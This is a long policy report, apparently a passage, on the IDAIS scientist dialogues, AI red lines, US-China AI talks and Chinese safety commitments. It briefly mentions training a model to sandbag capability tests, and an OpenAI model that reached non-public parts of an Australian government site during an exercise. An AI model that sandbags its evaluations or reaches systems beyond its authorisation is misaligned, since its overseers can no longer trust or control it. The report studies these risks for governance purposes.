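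With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments do not appear to have reached the agreement. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February and that the Geneva Dialogue would produce a clear list. In their account of the campaign's first months, they describe six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty, but they do not name a state that has adopted a list. They also count US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. This is hard to reconcile with the US position at the UN, or with Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

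### Can anyone draw the lines precisely enough?

Many states already have prohibitions related to AI, but mostly not the kind the Beijing signatories had in mind. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They give the example of sexual images of children. A model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce these images, but the images may appear in any country where people use the model. A law against making them lets police act against the user afterwards, while a prohibition on the capability would require the developer to remove it before release.

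Only 22% of the provisions in the study are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. One of the paper's authors works at The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call, and the campaign's two lead organisers gave feedback or helped to check the data, which is a reason to read the policy advice with some care. The count does little to make the campaign look successful, though, since it suggests that few governments outside the two AI powers have started work on the kind of red line that matters most for loss of control.

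One explanation is that such lines are hard to define. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The Beijing line on self-improvement addresses this risk, but the researchers were split on whether a red line was a good way to deal with it.

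Their main difficulty was drawing a line precise enough to apply that still covered the danger. One interviewee said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Suppose regulators forbid any model that scores above 80% on a test of AI research skills. Everyone can check the score, but a model at 79% may be just as dangerous, and a developer can train a model to do badly on the test. If regulators instead forbid "autonomous self-improvement", they address the right danger but must decide where it begins. Coding assistants already speed up the work of people building the next model. The Beijing line allows this if people approve and help, but the signatories did not specify how much help is enough.

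Interviewees also doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. They worried that a line drawn too early could block useful research, while one drawn too late would be useless. Several preferred mandatory reporting, which would let governments follow developments and decide how to respond as they occurred.

The study is small, and its sample was not random. Of the 182 people invited, 25 accepted. It also covers only one of the five Beijing red lines, probably the hardest to define. Testers can measure a model's help with weapons more directly, for instance by comparing how far novices get on a harmless substitute task with and without the model. So the interviews are good evidence against a simple ban on self-improvement but much weaker evidence against red lines in general.

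Supporters reply that companies have already begun to define the lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites OpenAI's framework, under which the company would halt further development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Governments would then have to harmonise and tighten existing definitions, which is easier than inventing them. This is a fair answer to critics who say nobody can write down a threshold, but a weaker one to those who say thresholds are vague, because many of the companies' own thresholds are vague.

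The organisers also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Under it, inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The comparison is most helpful on definitions. The convention bans any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, and separately lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor. Its members can update that list. An AI treaty could likewise combine a broad, permanent prohibition with technical thresholds that experts revise every year. This would answer much of the objection about precision and some of the objection about timing. The early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement fit this approach.

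It would help less with verification. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile of nerve agent, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in minutes. The Biological Weapons Convention, another of the campaign's precedents, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union broke it for years on a vast scale. The campaign suggests an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the network of institutes might play a role in it. Such a body would need access that the institutes do not now have. Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies or governments to increasingly withhold the systems most useful for research from the public. If they are right, a company could cross the red line on self-improvement without anyone outside knowing. Red lines therefore depend on reporting duties, and the IDAIS signatories were right to ask for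 registration as well.

The campaign's other precedent, the Mine Ban Treaty, shows that smaller states can agree on a ban without the great powers. But nearly every frontier developer is in the United States or China, so a treaty that neither country joined would bind hardly any of the companies that could cross the red lines.

### Emergency talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding includes no means of verification, and it probably required little of either side, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. It does show that the two rivals can state a shared prohibition on AI, which the UN has not managed to do. The official dialogue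 then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The US-China dialogue on AI resumed under Trump. During his visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials met several times before the next summit. Kratsios met the Chinese science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles for emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI again during trade consultations in September.

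After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announcements came even though Trump had dismissed fears of an existential threat from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese leaders and state-backed media had called an American executive's warnings fearmongering to help the United States. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI".

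The presidents had no formal agreement on AI to sign, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, likewise described no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought working-level contacts could stop future problems from escalating. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

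The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is the closest states have come to the emergency preparedness agreements in the Venice statement. The two governments have agreed to a form of incident reporting, which is a small part of the Venice list, but not to the other measures, such as contingency plans. As of mid-November they had not made public who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

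The announcements leave unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model, during an internal exercise, got into non-public parts of an Australian government site for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Australia, the country affected, is not part of the channel. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for giving notice, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. An alert system helps most in that situation, so the missing definitions are a serious defect, but officials could agree on them without a treaty.

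The American agenda for the dialogue covers more than the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The IDAIS signatories had asked for something similar, but exchanging practices does not oblige either side to adopt them, and China's public summary did not list these subjects.

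Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on a wider rule for military AI, but he described it in two ways. According to a Reuters report of the interview, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke first of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later only of having a human involved before the launch of a "major military operation". Only the second version would allow armed drones to pick their own targets after a general had ordered an offensive. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the agreement would work in practice. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

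## Did the dialogues influence China's measures, and how independent are they?

The strongest claim that IDAIS has changed government policy comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, one of its founders, who said in September 2024 that the statements had served as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in writing their AI policies. His remark appears in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, which FAR.AI published while SAIF was still one of its projects. Zhang did not name a policy. He may well know of uses that are not public, but he has an interest in the dialogues' success, so his claim needs other support.

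Four kinds of evidence could provide it:

- Timing: the measure came after the IDAIS statement, and Chinese officials had not asked for the same thing before.
- Wording: the measure shares phrases or a structure with the IDAIS statement that other texts lack.
- People: someone who signed the statement helped to write the measure.
- Citation: the measure, or an official responsible for it, refers to IDAIS.

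Timing can rule out influence but cannot establish it. The best evidence would be a citation of the dialogues. Overlap in participants is weaker evidence, because the same scientists attend many of the same meetings. For example, six of the eight people who planned the conference behind *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) had already signed an IDAIS statement. A Chinese adviser who took an idea from Bengio or Russell could have heard it at that conference as easily as at the IDAIS meeting in Venice.

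### The companies' safety commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance is a consortium that works under the guidance of the industry ministry. Seventeen companies signed its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December 2024, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and the three Chinese companies that have also signed the Seoul commitments. The table compares their six promises with the Seoul text and with what the IDAIS signatories wanted.

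| What the Chinese companies promised | Closest Seoul text | Closest IDAIS request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint a safety leader and team, and define "realistic" risk baselines | Clauses on responsibilities and on thresholds | Red lines common to all developers |
| Test and red-team models before release or update | Clause on assessing risks | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with outside checks |
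| Protect training data and users' data | None of the eight clauses | None |
| Secure hardware and software, and prepare for security incidents | Introductory promise to protect unreleased model weights | Independent audits of information security |
| Tell the public about models' capabilities and limitations | Introductory promise to report the same things | Registration and disclosure to governments |
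| Research frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Introductory promise to research risks to society | A third of AI research spending for safety |

Unlike the Seoul signatories, the Chinese companies did not promise to stop if a model proved too dangerous. They also did not promise outside audits. For large models, they prioritized testing performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law, and did not mention weapons or self-replication. A company could keep all six promises and still release a model that crossed several of the Beijing red lines.

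*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that the Chinese firms' commitments resemble the Seoul commitments, and some of the phrasing supports this. Both include nearly identical promises to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable fields of use, and to build AI that helps with society's most pressing challenges. These two promises go back to the voluntary commitments that American companies made at the White House in July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting. The Chinese commitments include none of the distinctive IDAIS requests.

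Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, could have taken those requests to the Alliance. Both had signed the Beijing statement nine months earlier, and both their companies signed the Alliance's commitments (ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). The commitments include no red lines, whether or not either man argued for them inside the Alliance.

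Wei Kai, who chairs the Alliance's general working group, and Hu Naying, who chairs a group on AI governance, later attended IDAIS and signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. Both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT led the work on the commitments. The dialogue ended on 25 July, and the revised commitments came out the next day at the World AI Conference, also in Shanghai. That was too soon for the statement to have shaped the revision, though the two officials may have discussed drafts with other participants.

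The revised text, *AI Security and Safety Commitments*, is in the name of the members of CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutes. According to Concordia AI, the first five promises stayed the same. The sixth now includes preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but it no longer mentions agents or robots and does not define the frontier risks. A new seventh promise is to take part in international dialogues on AI safety. This promise would suit IDAIS, but it equally suits CnAISDA, which exists largely to represent China in such talks.

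Five more companies signed the revised version, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, which brought the total to 22. Sources disagree on whether DeepSeek is still among them. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that DeepSeek was absent from the second round, but Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original 17. A reader also commented under the AI Frontiers article that the second round was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had disclosed in July how it was carrying out the original promises. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but together with Concordia AI's count it makes it doubtful that DeepSeek withdrew.

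Little is known about whether any of the companies have kept their promises. CAICT has published summaries of 43 common practices for keeping them, but Concordia AI found these too generic to show what individual companies do.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

CnAISDA has much closer personal ties to IDAIS. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a founder of the dialogues, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who has been CnAISDA's main public advocate, signed the same three. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, co-hosted CnAISDA's launch on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and helped to host the fourth IDAIS meeting five months later.

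The fullest account of how CnAISDA came about is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews. They mention the Oxford statement as one of several international steps that drew Chinese experts into AI safety. Another was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which leading Chinese academics had signed five months earlier. They give most weight to the Bletchley summit, where Chinese scientists and officials saw Britain and the United States announce safety institutes, and some began to want a Chinese one.

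The idea then gained support in China. At a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference in June 2024, comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to speak in favour of a Chinese institute. Tegmark had signed the Oxford statement, so an IDAIS participant did contribute, though not at an IDAIS event. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to position themselves for the role.

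The wording of CnAISDA's founding document is the best evidence for IDAIS influence here. The English version calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Venice signatories had combined red lines and early-warning thresholds in the same way five months earlier. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The document also refers to consensuses in the scientific community, which may well include the IDAIS statements, but it does not name them.

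Some ideas may have passed from China to the dialogues. The Venice statement's title describes AI safety as a global public good. Xue had led the drafting of a paper on the same theme, which several Chinese institutions published in July 2024, two months before he went to Venice. He had also chaired the advisory body behind China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which called for AI to remain under human control. When a later Chinese policy resembles an IDAIS statement, both may draw on ideas from the same Chinese advisers.

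CnAISDA also does little of what the Venice signatories wanted from a national safety authority, such as registering models or requiring safety cases. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of taking on domestic testing. It had no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Its website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

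Some member institutions do test models, however. CnAISDA's leaders had said that the government supported it, and Huo Fupeng, an official of China's main economic planning agency, publicly confirmed this in July 2025.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The closest match to the IDAIS statements is the framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. The two organisations also tested 18 leading models against these limits.

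Four of the five Beijing red lines have a clear counterpart in this list, while power seeking has no area of its own. The laboratory splits the Beijing line on replication and improvement into self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. American developers' frameworks already covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, so overlap on those subjects is weak evidence that IDAIS influenced the list. Self-replication and deception were less common in those frameworks, so their inclusion is stronger evidence.

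The timing is also consistent with influence. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow warning lines and red lines for AI. Two of his researchers, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, signed the Venice statement that September. The laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement there, but the framework must have been nearly finished by then. Any influence more likely came through the Venice meeting ten months earlier.

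The dialogues were not the only possible influence on the framework. The laboratory's testers used software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Concordia AI compared the framework with those of frontier developers elsewhere rather than with the IDAIS statements. The framework most likely draws on both the dialogues and these other sources. It is also voluntary guidance from a research laboratory, so even clear evidence that the dialogues influenced it would not confirm Zhang's claim about government regulation.

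### What Chinese officials have said

Officials have heard the proposals. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the officials who met the scientists in Beijing in March 2024 "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, though it does not name the officials. Shortly before the 2025 World AI Conference, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has signed several IDAIS statements, met Chen Jining. Chen is Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, which is made up of China's 24 most senior leaders. The official account does not show which dangers they discussed.

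Public citations are much harder to find. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements from 2023 to July 2026, and none of those it quotes refers to IDAIS. The memo is not a systematic search, because MIRI, an American institute that warns of extinction from AI, chose the quotations to show China's willingness to cooperate. Several of the quotations show that officials were making similar requests before the first IDAIS statement, in which the Oxford signatories called for a shutdown capacity on 31 October 2023. In July of that year, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". On 20 October, the last day of the Oxford meeting, the foreign ministry backed discussions on an international institution to govern AI.

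More recent statements come closer to the scientists' main concern. In April 2025 the Politburo called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI, which Singer and colleagues took as a sign that the group behind CnAISDA might be gaining influence. However, Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo that month, did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements. In July 2026 President Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted by Stanford University, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically over AI, but doubted that China's leaders understood the risk as AI safety researchers do. The day before Xi's call, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

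The lack of citations is only weak evidence against Zhang's claim, because Chinese leaders rarely credit outside advisers in public, least of all a forum run by a US non-profit. If a ministry used the Beijing statement in an internal paper, outsiders might not find out for decades.

### Money, invitations and signatories

SAIF's publicly listed grants total about $2.7 million. Of this, $1.08 million came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of work on extreme AI risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends his grants, lists $580,000 for SAIF and $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024. According to the fund's *Initiative Committee*, the IDAIS money came from a committee that approaches recipients instead of taking applications. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, lists $1,167,513 for SAIF on the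 recommendation of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The rest is from the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grants, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

More than four fifths of this money therefore comes from two sources that prioritize extreme risks from AI. The figures may be incomplete, and they do not show what the dialogues' hosts contributed.

Tallinn also funds much of the surrounding field. He has funded both lead organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as well as Bengio's institute in Montreal ($4 million in 2024) and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London dialogue. When one of these groups supports an IDAIS proposal, its support is not entirely independent. The same caution applies to research on the subject. Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the CnAISDA study, works at another organisation that Tallinn funds,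 and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the study, signed the Venice statement.

Adam Gleave, chief executive of SAIF's former parent, FAR.AI, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Gleave and Fynn Heide, who runs SAIF, both signed all of the first four statements, and three of Heide's colleagues also signed the Venice statement. The organisers are therefore partly endorsing their own work, though they are a small minority of the signatories.

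IDAIS publishes the signatories' names and job titles but does not explain how it chooses whom to invite. The four founders and SAIF presumably have the main say, perhaps with local hosts.

Although the dialogues are unofficial, some signatories have close ties to governments or companies. Besides Fu, they include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sana Khareghani, who once headed the British government's Office for AI. Some held public posts when they signed. Ong Chen Hui was a senior executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Wei and Hu worked at a Chinese government institute. The chairman and director of the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also signed the Beijing statement.

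From industry, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed at Venice and Shanghai. Zhipu's chief scientist signed at Venice, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun signed at Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was also advising xAI and Scale AI when he signed the Shanghai statement. These signatories know how companies work, and their support for strict rules is, if anything, more convincing because their employers would have to pay for many of the proposals. However, a large developer can afford audits more easily than a small rival can.

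### Criticism and replies

Nobody appears to have published a critique of IDAIS by name. Critics have, however, raised objections to similar efforts, and several apply here.

Some think that scientists who warn of extinction distract from harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued this in March 2023 in response to an open letter, signed by Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, that called for a pause in AI development. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks the fears of extinction are badly exaggerated. Bengio and Hinton have signed IDAIS statements, but LeCun did not sign any of the first four. Because the signatories already agree on the danger, their consensus cannot show what AI scientists in general believe.

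*International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers by the American think tank IAPS, focuses on meetings about catastrophic risks with participants from both the United States and China, and aims to help those meetings reduce the risks. This aim suggests a good defence of the guest list, because organisers who want to reduce the risks need participants who take them seriously. But it does not justify presenting the dialogues' statements as the view of the whole field.

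In October 2023 *Politico* reported that a programme backed by Open Philanthropy was placing AI policy fellows in congressional offices, and critics told the magazine that the network steered lawmakers towards speculative dangers. Open Philanthropy's grants to SAIF are open to the same objection. The published record does not show that any funder dictated a statement, and Bengio and Russell had warned of these risks before SAIF existed. The money more plausibly affects which scientists have a well-organised platform than what they say.

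Chinese participants face different constraints. Singer and colleagues note that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. A professor in that position might find it much easier to sign a call for international cooperation than to criticise a Chinese ministry. But the scientists have not always been cautious. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao told an audience that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" by AI. Fu has publicly disagreed with Bengio over open-source models, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find. Her position also suits China, which has many of the leading open-source developers, so it is better evidence that participants can disagree with one another than that they can disagree with the Chinese government.

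Singer and colleagues also give reason to think that such talks serve diplomacy more than policy. They say the Chinese government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, while its priority at home remains economic growth. But they also say that the Chinese experts' concern is genuine, and that the new body puts these experts in a better position to push for domestic rules.

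Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* offers a more ambitious defence, comparing IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. It credits Pugwash with influence on several arms control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. (Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice dialogue.) Pugwash first met in 1957 and the test ban followed in 1963, so three years without a treaty doesn't prove that IDAIS has failed. Researchers could trace much of the influence of such contacts on Soviet policy only after the Cold War, when archives opened and former officials began to talk. The comparison is weaker on substance, because governments in the Pugwash era were already negotiating over tests they could detect from abroad, whereas nobody can yet reliably verify from outside what a developer is training.
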